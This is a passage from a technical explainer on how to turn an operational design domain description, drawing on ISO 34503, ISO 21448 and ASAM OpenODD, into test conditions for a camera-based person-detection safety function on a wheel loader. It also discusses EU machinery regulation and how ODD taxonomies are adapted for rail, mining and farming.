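# Deriving test conditions for machine-vision safety functions from a description of the operational design domain

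## What a machine-vision safety function is and why its operating conditions must be written down

A machine-vision safety function reduces a risk by recognising something in camera images, usually a person or part of one, and triggering a safe reaction such as a stop. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) gives these industrial examples: monitoring the danger zone at a circular saw, guided vehicles in factories, and autonomous construction vehicles. Some of these products are already on the market, but so far only as assistance functions.

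Cameras appeal to machine builders because recognition software can distinguish a worker from a heap of gravel, so the machine need not stop for the gravel. Older protective devices cannot make this distinction. A light curtain reacts to whatever breaks its beams, and a pressure mat to whatever stands on it. However, the software's performance depends on conditions that hardly affect a pressure mat, such as the position of the sun, what the person is wearing, and how dirty the lens is. Engineers cannot test every such situation, so they write down the conditions in which the function has to work (its operational design domain, or ODD), break that description into factors, and turn combinations of factors into tests.

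### From the scene to the stop

A hypothetical wheel loader, an articulated machine with a front bucket, moves gravel around a yard. It reverses at up to 10 km/h, has a rear camera, and must stop for a person behind it. All figures in this example are illustrative.

A chain of steps connects the person to the brakes. Light from the sky or a floodlight falls on the person and the background. Some of it reaches the lens, perhaps through a film of dust. The image sensor collects it for a few milliseconds and turns it into a grid of numbers. Recognition software, today usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures, searches the grid and returns candidate persons, each with a position and a confidence score. A decision stage compares the score with a threshold, checks whether the position lies in the loader's path, and often waits until several images in a row agree. It sends a signal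 to the brakes, or to a buzzer in a simpler product, only after these checks.

The system can lose track of the person at any of these steps, and an early loss is hard to correct later. If low sun saturates half the sensor, the software cannot find the silhouette of a person in that half. At the decision stage, a high threshold prevents needless stops for bollards and shadows but also discards faint detections of real people at dusk.

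### How far away detection has to succeed

The loader's speed and brakes fix how early the chain must deliver its result. Suppose that 0.5 s pass between the image in which the software finds the person and the moment the brakes take hold, and that the loader then slows at 3 m/s². At 10 km/h, which is 2.78 m/s, the stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking:

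v·t + v²/(2a) = 2.78 × 0.5 + 2.78²/(2 × 3) = 1.39 + 1.29 ≈ 2.7 m

A person standing still must therefore be at least 2.7 m from the rear edge of the machine in the image that triggers the stop, before any margin is added. A "miss" is a trial in which the target was present and the function did not detect it in time. If the software first detects the person at 2.0 m, the loader rolls 1.39 m before it begins to brake, has 0.61 m left, and strikes the person at about 7 km/h. That trial is a miss, although a log of detections would show it as a success.

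This distance depends strongly on its inputs. Two more confirming images, at ten images per second, add 0.2 s of delay and 0.56 m of travel. On wet clay that halves the deceleration, the distance grows to about 4.0 m. At 5 km/h it shrinks to about 1.0 m. Someone walking towards the loader at 1.5 m/s covers another 2.1 m during the 1.4 s stop. Because the state of the ground affects the stopping distance, it belongs in the description of operating conditions even though it may not change the camera image.

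### Failure with nothing broken

Safety engineering for control systems developed around faults such as a broken cable, a stuck memory cell or a programming mistake. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Wolny and colleagues list it with ISO 13849, which covers machinery, and the general standard IEC 61508 among the safety standards written without AI in mind. The traditional remedies for faults, duplicate channels and self-tests, do little against low sun. Two identical cameras side by side, running the same software, are likely to miss the same person at the same moment, and both will still pass their self-tests.

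For this kind of failure, ISO (2022) published a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. ISO 26262 assumes that a system which works as intended is safe. ISO 21448 covers cases in which such a system is unsafe, and its introduction specifically mentions functions that use machine learning. A network's failure to recognise crouching people could also be called a systematic fault, like a fault in any badly designed part. ISO accepts that such insufficiencies could be read this way, but says that the measures against them are different and complement those of ISO 26262.

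In ISO's model, a hazard arises only when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in the system. The insufficiency is either a technical limit, such as a sensor that cannot cope with strong contrast, or a gap in the system's specification. A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that causes the system to react hazardously or fail to react, although nothing has broken. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. This hazard would not arise with a better classifier or on a road without such signs.

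On the loader, sun 10° above the horizon could be a triggering condition for a camera with a limited contrast range. A gap in the specification is harder to spot. For example, if the specification omits that fitters crouch behind the machine to look at a hydraulic hose, nobody may collect training pictures of crouching people, and the function will still be working as specified when it fails to react to one. Triggering conditions can also build up gradually, for example when dust settles on the lens over a shift as daylight fades. ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has shown that it triggers the failure, and much of the testing is done to find out which potential conditions do.

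ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles, so the loader's manufacturer can reasonably borrow its concepts but cannot claim that the standard covers the loader. Wolny and colleagues expect automotive standards of this type to be adaptable to machinery, since the car industry faced the problems of complex, software-driven systems first.

### The operational design domain

The term ODD also comes from the car industry. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, takes the definition from SAE J3016, the road-vehicle industry's vocabulary for driving automation. SAE J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a vehicle or driving feature is "specifically designed to ...", including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of traffic or certain road features. ISO 21448 has nearly the same definition and adds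 that "designed" means "specified" and that the system's own state, such as its speed or what its sensors can perceive, is part of the domain. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* widens the definition to any AI system and mentions assistance features for heavy construction machinery among the applications.

An ODD is the set of conditions that somebody has decided to design the machine for. The operational domain is whatever occurs where the machine works, designed for or not. The loader's ODD might cover gravel yards, dry or wet but without snow, with at least 20 lux on the ground (a dimly lit car park) and speeds up to 10 km/h. Its operational domain also includes a November morning when one of the floodlights has failed and the light may be below 20 lux.

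Hawkins gives two reasons for limits on operating conditions. Sensors and software may interpret the surroundings correctly only under certain conditions, and his example is cameras in bright sunlight at oblique angles. The vehicle may also be able to act reliably only under certain conditions, since water or ice affects its stopping distance. Once the limits are explicit, the developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state. Detection is awkward for the loader because a driver cannot judge by eye whether the yard has 20 lux or 12. Unless the machine measures the light itself, the limit is stated in the manual but not checked during operation.

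Operating conditions should be written down because people test what is listed. Hawkins warns that important conditions left out of the ODD may never enter the assurance process and may surface later as unanticipated hazards. The written ODD is also used to judge whether test sites, simulations and training data cover enough of those conditions.

A written limit also settles how to classify a failure. If the loader misses a person in 30 lux, inside its ODD, the function was not good enough. If it misses one in 12 lux, the operator was using it outside its specification. In ISO 21448's terms, which were written for road vehicles, this is direct misuse, even if nothing on the machine prevented it. A manufacturer could make its tests easier by narrowing the ODD, but the standard limits this by also covering reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as working in a yard where a floodlight has failed.

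The right level of detail is a matter of judgement. Very detailed descriptions become unmanageable, and Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and refining only the elements where more detail turns out to affect the vehicle.

### From the domain to a test case

Getting from a page of description to something a test team can set up in a yard takes a few more terms.

| Term | Meaning | On the loader (illustrative) |
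|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | A hierarchical list of the attributes by which engineers describe a domain | Environment, then lighting, then illuminance |
| Factor | One property of the scene or the sensor that can change whether the function detects its target | Illuminance behind the machine |
| Level | One value or range of a factor that the tester chooses | 20 lux |
| Test condition | One combination of levels, one for each factor | 20 lux, crouching, dark jacket, dusty lens |
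| Test case | A test condition made concrete, with positions, timing, expected reaction and pass criterion | The same, with a dummy 6 m behind the loader and a required stop at least 0.5 m short of it |

There are ready-made taxonomies, such as ISO 34503 for automated road vehicles, and ready-made tests, such as the test principles of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

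Developers of automated vehicles describe the same descent in terms of scenarios. A scene, in ISO's usage, is a snapshot, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. Scenarios come at three levels of precision, which one sentence can pass through in turn:

- **Functional:** a person is behind the loader while it reverses.
- **Logical:** a person, standing or crouching, is 3 to 10 m behind the loader while it reverses at 2 to 10 km/h in 20 to 50,000 lux.
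- **Concrete:** a person in a dark jacket crouches 6 m behind the loader, on its centre line, while it reverses at 10 km/h in 20 lux with dust on the lens.

Anyone on site can check whether the functional sentence is plausible. The logical sentence gives ranges and can serve as a specification, but nobody can run it as a test because it contains an unlimited number of situations. A team can run the concrete sentence right away, but it represents only one point in those ranges. Most of the difficulty in deriving test conditions is in choosing which points within the logical sentence's ranges to make concrete, and justifying that choice.

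### Warning aids, safety components and the law

If the loader's camera only feeds a screen and a buzzer, it is a warning aid. The driver still has to look, and the manufacturer does not count the camera as reducing risk in the risk assessment. Once the manufacturer relies on the camera to stop the machine, perhaps dropping another safeguard because of it, the camera is a safety component.

According to a UK government memorandum reproduced in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the EU's AI Act treats AI as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure could endanger health and safety. Features for convenience, automation or better performance are excluded. The failure criterion leaves a grey area. Drivers who have worked with a reliable buzzer for a year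 may stop looking over their shoulder, and a missed warning can then endanger someone, however the product is marketed.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will govern machines sold in the European Union from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Some older summaries, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), still give the date as 14 January. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* traces the change to a corrigendum of July 2023.

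Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists six categories of product that must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. Two of the categories concern AI. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and the other is machinery with such systems built in.

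Whether the loader's camera belongs in Part A is disputed, because its network, like most, stops learning before it leaves the factory. Wolny and colleagues read "self-evolving" as learning during use, which keeps a frozen network out of Part A. On that reading, protective devices that detect people fall under Part B of the same annex. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* also counts training before use, and gives the example of a safety camera that detects people around robots. The institute acknowledges that the term has no official definition, and it sells the examinations that its reading would make compulsory. Its argument still has some force, because it rests on dependence on data, opacity and autonomy, all of which a frozen network can have, but the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports Wolny and colleagues' reading.

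The dispute makes little practical difference for now. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a manufacturer may certify a Part B product itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has cited for the purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body must be involved. In August 2026 EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standard under the regulation yet addressed AI, so the loader's camera would probably need a notified body on either reading. Which reading is right will start to matter once such a standard exists. The Commission's non-binding guide to the regulation might settle the dispute, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that the guide's editorial group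 had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions.

Amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, obliges the Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These include risk management, data governance and technical documentation. In the meantime, EUROGIP notes that manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards made for the AI Act.

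An international standard for AI in safety functions is also in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report that describes risk factors and available methods. Its successor, TS 22440, is to contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* entry lists Part 1 as a project begun in February 2025. ISO/IEC's Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and there is no sign that it has been published since. Wolny and colleagues point out that the regulations state only general safety objectives and leave the technical detail to standards. Until those standards exist, the manufacturer has to work out the loader's test conditions and persuade a notified body that they suffice.

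## Describing the domain with ISO 34503 and with actors, activities, environment and sensors

The loader's manufacturer can start from ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), a 29-page taxonomy of operating conditions with rules for turning it into an ODD. ISO wrote it mainly for automated driving at levels 3 and 4, where the vehicle drives itself under limited conditions. At level 3 a person has to take over on request, which level 4 does not require. A loader with a driver in the cab is at neither level, so its manufacturer can use the standard as a checklist but is not required to follow it.

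The free preview of ISO 34503 contains the general rules and most of the clauses on roads, but only the headings of the clauses on weather, light and traffic. A team that wants ISO's exact classes of rain or light has to buy the full text.

### What ISO 34503 lists

ISO 34503 sorts all attributes into three classes. Scenery elements have a fixed location, even if their state changes, so traffic lights and bridges that open for ships are scenery. Environmental conditions are weather, atmosphere and data connections. Dynamic elements are those that move, including the automated vehicle itself, which the standard calls the subject vehicle.

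Scenery has the longest list: zones, drivable area, junctions, basic road structures, special structures and temporary structures. Drivable area divides into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. The types run from motorways down to parking spaces and "shared space", where vehicles mix with pedestrians. They do not include a gravel yard, although "industrial zone" appears under zones. Some of the geometry applies directly to the yard. ISO lists upward and downward slopes, and a ramp in the yard changes the loader's stopping distance and the strip of ground in its camera's view.

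Environmental conditions comprise weather (air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall), particulates such as dust and fog, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements comprise the subject vehicle and traffic agents. A traffic agent is anyone who uses a road, the pavement or the spaces beside it, so a lorry driver and a child on foot are both traffic agents.

ISO declares all attributes equally important, but the table of contents lists about eight pages on scenery, four on environmental conditions and two on dynamic elements. The priorities are nearly the reverse for a camera that detects people behind a loader. Light and the appearance of people matter a great deal there, while lane markings hardly matter.

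ISO 34503 had two national forerunners. In September 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, describes it as a preliminary set of attributes in six main categories. BSI, the UK's standards body, published a taxonomy, *PAS 1883*, in August 2020. A PAS is a specification that BSI can produce quickly to meet an immediate need, and it can later serve as British input to an international standard. PAS 1883 seems to have done so, since ASAM, an association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, describes ISO 34503 as using the PAS 1883 taxonomy and adding a format for definitions.

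### Rules for writing a definition

A taxonomy only names the attributes, so defining an ODD also requires stating which values are included and which are excluded. ISO 34503 sets rules for doing this.

An author may define the domain at any level of the hierarchy, but naming a parent attribute includes all the predefined attributes beneath it. In ISO's example, a vehicle can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 mm/h. Its definition should specify light rain, because "rainfall" alone would also include a cloudburst.

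Attributes can also depend on each other. ISO gives the example of a vehicle limited to 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. The loader's speed limit could similarly depend on the ground, with 10 km/h allowed on gravel and 5 km/h on wet clay. With the illustrative figures for its brakes, the lower limit would cut the stopping distance on wet clay from about 4.0 m to 1.3 m. Limits may also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

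The author must give an objective measurement for every attribute, such as "below 20 lux" rather than "poor light". If the list does not fit the site, ISO 34503 allows the author to add attributes, but each one must be justified, put in the right place in the hierarchy and consistent with the existing ones. Without such additions, the standard could not be used for trains, mines or factories.

Someone other than the manufacturer can also write the ODD. ISO mentions a city council that writes one into its procurement documents, and a quarry owner could do the same for a yard. ISO calls the conditions at the place of use the target operational domain. It uses "operational domain" by itself more loosely, for any set of conditions, including synthetic ones in a test. ISO's text is inconsistent about whether the target domain or the ODD is larger. It first describes the target domain as often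 a superset of the ODD, then says that one can generally expect the ODD to be the superset. The first sentence probably describes what usually happens, and the second what a buyer would demand. Where conditions in the yard go beyond the ODD, ISO expects measures to reduce the risk. For the loader, this could be a rule against reversing after a floodlight fails.

### When the definition is silent

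Suppose the loader's definition gives limits for rain, dust and light but does not mention fog. Fog is outside the ODD if the definition is restrictive, because a restrictive definition excludes every condition it does not list. A permissive definition includes every condition it does not rule out, so the manufacturer would have promised, perhaps unintentionally, that the function works in any fog in the yard.

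The choice between a permissive and a restrictive definition changes the test plan. Under a permissive definition, the team must test in fog of any density, whereas a restrictive one requires the manufacturer to tell the operator about fog and consider what happens when the loader works in it anyway. The choice also determines whether a missed detection in fog counts against the function or the operator.

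ASAM recommends the restrictive mode as the general default. Its main argument, quoted from a British project that built a catalogue of driving scenarios, is that a restrictive definition clearly excludes conditions missing from the taxonomy, while a permissive one leaves their status unclear. Steam from a wash bay could be such a condition in the loader's yard. The restrictive mode also fits the SAE definition better, since engineers can hardly have designed a system specifically for a condition they did not foresee. ASAM still allows the permissive mode for very broad domains, but advises authors to state numerical limits in both modes. Otherwise, a permissive definition that omits lane width implies that an ordinary car can drive in a lane 1.5 m wide.

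The restrictive mode makes the definition longer, and if the definition leaves out too many harmless conditions, the people in the yard will stop taking it seriously. The mode can also admit conditions the author did not intend. An author who enters "particulates" because the yard is dusty also includes fog, under the rule about parent attributes. ISO has a similar rule for zones: everything inside a named zone belongs to the ODD unless the author explicitly excludes it. Entering "industrial zone" can therefore include much of what the author carefully left out elsewhere in the document.

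Shakeri, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), makes the opposite assumption in his formal model. If a specification doesn't mention an attribute, the system permits all of its values. He notes that a specification might omit smoke either because the vehicle can't measure it or because the sensors work in smoke anyway. These cases are very different for a safety function, but the permissive assumption treats them the same, allowing smoke in both. The loader's manufacturer should therefore choose the restrictive mode and list fog only if testing shows it is harmless.

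### What ISO 34503 asks of testing, and what it leaves open

ISO requires developers to use the ODD in the scenario-based safety evaluation set out in the companion standard, ISO 34502. They first analyse the ODD to derive a set of test scenarios. Then they add what the people and vehicles around the system do and how the system should respond. On the loader, "wet gravel, 20 lux, a person on foot" is part of the ODD. It becomes a scenario when the person steps out from behind a stockpile and the loader has to stop. The developers then refine the scenario until it is concrete enough to run.

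ISO also calls for tests inside the ODD, on its boundary and outside it. With a lower limit of 20 lux, these could be tests at 30, 20 and 12 lux. The expected result is different outside the ODD, and ISO gives the example of a system that rejects an attempt to switch it on. At 12 lux, the loader might pass the test by telling the driver that the function is unavailable. ISO also requires a comparison of the finished set of scenarios with the ODD to show how much of the domain the tests cover.

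The scope statement of ISO 34503 explicitly excludes test procedures. A team that fully follows the standard knows that it must test at the domain's boundary, but needs other sources to determine what kind of dummy to use or how often to repeat a trial.

The scope also excludes requirements for monitoring, which means checking during operation whether present conditions are still inside the ODD. The body of the document still discusses monitoring at some length, but the wording changed during drafting. In ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft issued for comment, the system "shall perceive" its operating environment. The published text has "will perceive", which turns a requirement into a description. One requirement remains, that the system or a dispatcher must be able to compare the current conditions with the defined ODD. The manufacturer decides how accurately and how often. On the loader,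 the nearest thing to a dispatcher is the driver, so the requirement is hard to satisfy without a light sensor.

### Machine-readable definitions

People can interpret "no operation in heavy rain" differently, and a program can apply it only if "heavy" is defined by a number. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, point out that ISO 34503 and the NHTSA framework typically rely on natural language and provide no standard way to exchange definitions, which makes them awkward to connect to automated test tools.

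ASAM OpenODD is meant to fill this gap. In one of the two trial notations in ASAM's concept paper, part of the loader's definition might look like this (the taxonomy file and its terms are invented):

```
MODE Restrictive
INCLUDE yard_taxonomy
MEASURE illuminance TYPE numeric UNITS lux
DETERMINE lit WHEN illuminance >= 20
SUITABLE gravel_yard WHEN lit
```

The definition does not need a line excluding snow, because its first line excludes everything unlisted. If the definition is complete, a program can check whether any recorded or planned situation lies within the ODD. A test team can run this program on a few thousand scenarios to find those that lie outside the ODD by mistake.

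A program can also compare two definitions. ASAM's example compares a vehicle's definition with a city's. The vehicle cannot handle cyclists, dense traffic, fog or snow, all of which may occur in the city, so it is not allowed to drive itself there. Its top speed is 50 km/h and the surrounding traffic moves at 60 km/h, but this is not an obstacle because the vehicle only has to cope with faster traffic, not match its speed. Judging the speeds required a person who understood what they meant. The same comparison between the loader's ODD and a customer's description of the yard would produce a list of gaps before the sale, such as a night shift under a single floodlight.

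ASAM (2025) released OpenODD version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 and offers it free of charge. It covers the ODD as well as the operational domain and its current and target variants. Users can write definitions in YAML (a plain-text data format), spreadsheets or ASAM's own scenario language. OpenODD does not require a particular taxonomy. Iggulden (2026), in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026*, reports a talk by Andreas Richter of Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, who called the format "taxonomy-agnostic" and showed a taxonomy that his company had developed internally. A machine builder could use a taxonomy for gravel yards in the same way.

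Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO 34503 taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. They divided it into templates for scenery, environment and dynamic elements, with a type and a permitted range for each value. A user fills in a template, and Pkl checks the result and converts it into a standard data file. When the researchers entered a speed limit of 31 where the template allowed at most 30, Pkl reported an error at that line and produced no file. Some attributes, such as the direction of travel, have no default, so the user cannot skip them.

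Other attributes have defaults, which deserve some suspicion because nobody chose them for this particular machine. Skoglund and colleagues call their definition restrictive because whoever writes it must specify the parameters explicitly, yet they also see an advantage in letting parameters "not in focus" take default values. They advise setting the safety-critical parameters explicitly, and a template for the loader could enforce this by giving those parameters no default.

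The result is incomplete by the researchers' own criteria. Pkl does not track versions or link a parameter to the requirement behind it, and somebody still has to translate between the taxonomy terms and the names in the code. Neither Pkl nor OpenODD can check whether a limit is right. If the template allows anything from 1 to 100,000 lux, a limit of 20 lux mistyped as 2 passes every check. The researchers plan to develop an ODD for forestry.

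### Actors, activities, environment and sensors

The three classes in ISO 34503 suit a vehicle that has to navigate a road. A machine-vision safety function has a narrower task, and a test team can describe its domain under four headings instead. Actors are the people to be detected, the machine, and any other vehicles or animals nearby. Activities are what the people and the machine do. The environment is the place, its weather and its light. Sensors are the camera and everything between the scene and the image, including any dirt on the lens.

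Most of ISO 34503 goes into this four-part split without trouble.

| ISO 34503 | Four-part split | On the loader (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Environment | Fenced gravel yard |
| Drivable area: type, geometry, edge, surface | Environment | Wet gravel, a ramp to the hopper |
| Drivable area: lanes and signs; junctions | Environment, mostly unused | No marked lanes |
| Basic, special and temporary structures | Environment | Weighbridge, site fence |
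| Weather, particulates | Environment | Rain, dust in the air |
| Illumination | Environment | 20 lux under floodlights, low sun |
| Connectivity | Environment, if the function uses it | None, since the camera works alone |
| Traffic agents | Actors | Fitter, visiting lorry driver |
| Subject vehicle | Actors; its speed goes under activities | Loader reversing at up to 10 km/h |
| No class of its own; behaviour belongs to the scenario | Activities | Fitter kneeling to check a hose |
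| Outside the three classes; an annex covers vehicle-internal aspects | Sensors | Camera at 2 m, dust on the lens |

Some entries are debatable. A gravel stockpile stays in place during a shift, so it would probably count as scenery under ISO 34503, but the loader moves it from one end of the yard to the other within a week. The test team only has to assign it to a category and record what it can hide.

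The last two rows need more attention, because nothing in the three classes prompts an author to fill them in.

### Where activities belong

ISO deliberately keeps behaviour out of the ODD. An ODD describes the conditions, and a scenario adds what the participants do in them. ASAM makes the same distinction, treating part of an ODD as a scenario once somebody defines the behaviour of the actors in it. This separation lets a team combine one ODD with any number of behaviours from a library.

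This works less well for the loader, because an activity changes what the camera sees. The fitter at the hydraulic hose has his back to the lens and is half hidden by a rear wheel. A sheet of plywood hides the torso of the person carrying it. Both people count as "a person on foot" in the ODD, and a library built from road traffic is more likely to contain people crossing than people kneeling behind a machine. If the team first considers these cases when it writes scenarios, it may already have completed the set of training pictures without them.

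People on site also find activities easier to talk about than postures. If the team asks a fitter which body postures occur behind the loader, he will probably say "standing", but if they ask what he does there, he will mention the hose, the grease points and the bolt he dropped last week. The team can then translate each answer into postures, carried objects and hiding places.

The machine's own activity belongs here as well. Reversing away from a stockpile in a straight line is easier for the function than reversing in a tight curve. In a curve, the loader's path swings away from the middle of the image, and a person near the edge may be the one in danger. ISO 34503 covers speed under the subject vehicle, but speed alone does not distinguish these two manoeuvres.

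The actor and activity categories overlap somewhat, since "crouching" could be a property of the actor or part of an activity. This does no harm if the team lists the activity as the source and enters the posture once as a factor.

### Whether the camera belongs in the ODD

The camera needs its own heading in the domain description because dust, for example, can be on the lens as well as in the air. Airborne dust is a particulate that settles or blows away within minutes, but dust on the lens degrades every picture until somebody wipes it off, even when the air is clean. A team that lists "dust" only under the environment will probably test a dusty yard with a clean camera.

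The camera's mounting also affects what is in view. Suppose the camera sits 2 m above the ground at the rear edge of the machine and the lower edge of its view points 50° below the horizontal. The nearest visible ground is then 2/tan 50° ≈ 1.7 m behind the machine. If a knock bends the bracket up by 10°, this distance grows to 2/tan 40° ≈ 2.4 m. A strip of ground 0.7 m deep is now out of view, along with most of a person lying there, even though nothing in the yard has changed.

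Authorities disagree on whether such things are part of an ODD. Shakeri first objects to the word "taxonomy". He holds that an ODD is a property of one specific system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change, so a general list of rain, roads and traffic cannot be a taxonomy of it. In his view, ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 therefore classify the operational domain and are misnamed.

His formal model makes the distinction precise. Each attribute has a set of possible values, and the operational domain is the set of all combinations of them. A specification is a list of statements about the attributes, and the ODD is the subset of combinations that satisfy it. With only two of the loader's attributes, illuminance E and snow s, this gives:

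OD = [0, 100,000] lux × {snow, no snow}

ODD = {(E, s) in OD : E ≥ 20 lux and s = no snow}

If the manufacturer fits a more sensitive camera, the 20 may drop to 5, but the first line stays the same. The camera helps determine where the boundary runs but is not one of the attributes.

ISO standards treat the system's own state differently. ISO 21448 counts it as part of the ODD. ISO 34503 lists the subject vehicle among the dynamic elements but covers vehicle-internal aspects in a non-binding annex, under the separate name "operational design conditions". A note in the main text refers to the annex for constraints on the system "apart from the ODD".

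Shakeri is right that changing a sensor moves the boundary, and his complaint about the name is fair. His argument for excluding the system from the attributes is weaker. He defines the operational domain as attributes of the physical surroundings, but one of the three statements in his example limits the vehicle's speed. If speed can be an attribute even though it is not part of the surroundings, so can dust on the lens.

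It helps to separate the camera's design from its condition. The model, resolution and intended mounting height are fixed for each version of the loader. They belong at the start of the document, and if any of them changes, the team has to review every limit and repeat the tests that support it. Dirt, misalignment and ageing vary during use, as light does, so the team has to vary them in its tests, no matter where the document lists them.

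A manufacturer that agrees with Shakeri can keep one description of the yard for all its machines, write a separate ODD for each version of the camera, and attach a list of sensor conditions to each ODD. A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 includes the sensor conditions as a branch of the ODD and must revise that branch before reusing the document for another machine. Both approaches produce the same test conditions if they are applied properly.

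The two arrangements lead to different conclusions when the function misses a detection with a dirty lens. If the ODD includes a limit on lens condition, such as a film that blocks 10% of the light, a thicker film takes the loader outside its ODD, and the function should detect this and alert the driver. If the ODD does not include lens condition, the loader was working inside its domain and the function failed. The first arrangement makes duties clearer, but the manufacturer may be tempted to specify only "clean lens", even though no lens in the yard stays clean for a whole shift. A limit on dirt is useful only if it allows for a normal working day and the machine can detect when the film exceeds it.

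## Adapting the taxonomy to trains, mines, farms and factories

ISO 34503 lets authors add attributes to its list if they justify each one. Much of the list concerns lanes, junctions and signs, so additions alone are not enough for a machine that never drives on a road. Together, the published adaptations for other machines suggest a procedure: keep the attributes that carry over, delete those that do not, add attributes specific to the machine's work, and change the scales and units.

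For railways, *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) uses ISO 34503 as its model. For mines, *A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining (ODD-UM)* (Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues, 2022) combines the British taxonomy PAS 1883 with ISO 17757, the safety standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. For farming, *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) extends ASAM OpenODD into the Ag-ODD framework. The Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table (EMESRT), a group of mining companies, started from accidents instead of attributes.

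### Keeping what carries over

Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon asked whether each road attribute transfers to rail directly, after changes or not at all. Weather, airborne particles and light transferred almost unchanged, since these conditions occur on railways as they do on roads. Their paper also reprints ISO's rain classes, so a team can look them up without buying the standard: light (below 2.5 mm/h), moderate (up to 7.6), heavy (up to 50), violent (up to 100) and cloudburst.

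An attribute belongs in the taxonomy only if it matters for the function's task. A train at 100 km/h that slows at 0.7 m/s² (an illustrative figure) needs 27.8²/(2 × 0.7) ≈ 550 m to stop, which is often beyond the range of its sensors. At 25 km/h it needs about 34 m. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon therefore see a use for on-board perception only where trains run on sight, as in shunting, or in special cases such as entering a station. Fog matters much more for a camera on a shunting locomotive than for one on an express, which relies on the signalling system to keep its track clear.

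ISO 17757 makes the operating environment a precondition for risk assessment but does not list the conditions to consider, so each mine would need to draw up its own list. Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues first checked that road vehicles and mining machines have comparable parts for sensing, planning and control. They then assigned the standard's warnings to the three road classes. Deteriorating terrain maps went under scenery; dust and poor lighting went under environmental conditions; and machine speed went under dynamic elements. This showed that mining conditions fit into the road classes, but not that someone who reads those classes will think of all the mining conditions.

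Even attributes that carry over need checking against the current edition of the standard. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon list temperature as one of their own additions, but the published ISO 34503 already includes air temperature under weather. They may have missed this because they based an earlier draft on PAS 1883, which seems to list only wind, rainfall and snowfall under weather.

### Deleting what does not apply

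A train cannot leave its track, so Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon removed the road edge. They replaced lanes with a "rail specification", which covers the track gauge, the space around the track that must stay clear, the sleepers, the track bed and any parallel tracks. They also left out the road elements that a tram meets, and suggest combining the road and rail taxonomies for trams. The loader's team would have to restore some road attributes if drivers reversed out through the yard gate onto a public road.

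Some conditions that do not occur inside a site can still affect it. Rain does not fall in a mine beyond the entrance, but Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues point out that it can still cause standing water on the roadway. A team that removes rain from the taxonomy for a mine should therefore keep standing water.

An ODD for an indoor site can omit most of the taxonomy's weather branch. *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, written for National Highways by the British transport research company TRL, contrasts factories, where every aspect of the surroundings can be specified, with construction sites, where this is impossible. A factory can therefore set a limit in the ODD and alter the building to meet it, for example by fitting blinds to a skylight that lets low sun onto a circular saw. A gravel yard can't block the sun this way, so either the safety function has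 to work in low sun or the machine has to stop for half an hour.

Deleting an attribute is different from excluding one of its values. The loader's ODD excludes snow, but snow may well fall on the yard in winter, so the attribute has to stay in the taxonomy with "no snow" as its only permitted value. If the team deletes it, nobody will plan a test of what the function does when snow starts to fall. The team can delete roundabouts because the yard has none. In general, a team can safely delete a condition that cannot occur on the site or cannot affect the function, but not one that the function handles badly.

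ODD-UM makes this mistake less likely because it is a checklist. A user excludes a condition by leaving its box empty, so the next reader can still see the condition.

### Adding what the work brings

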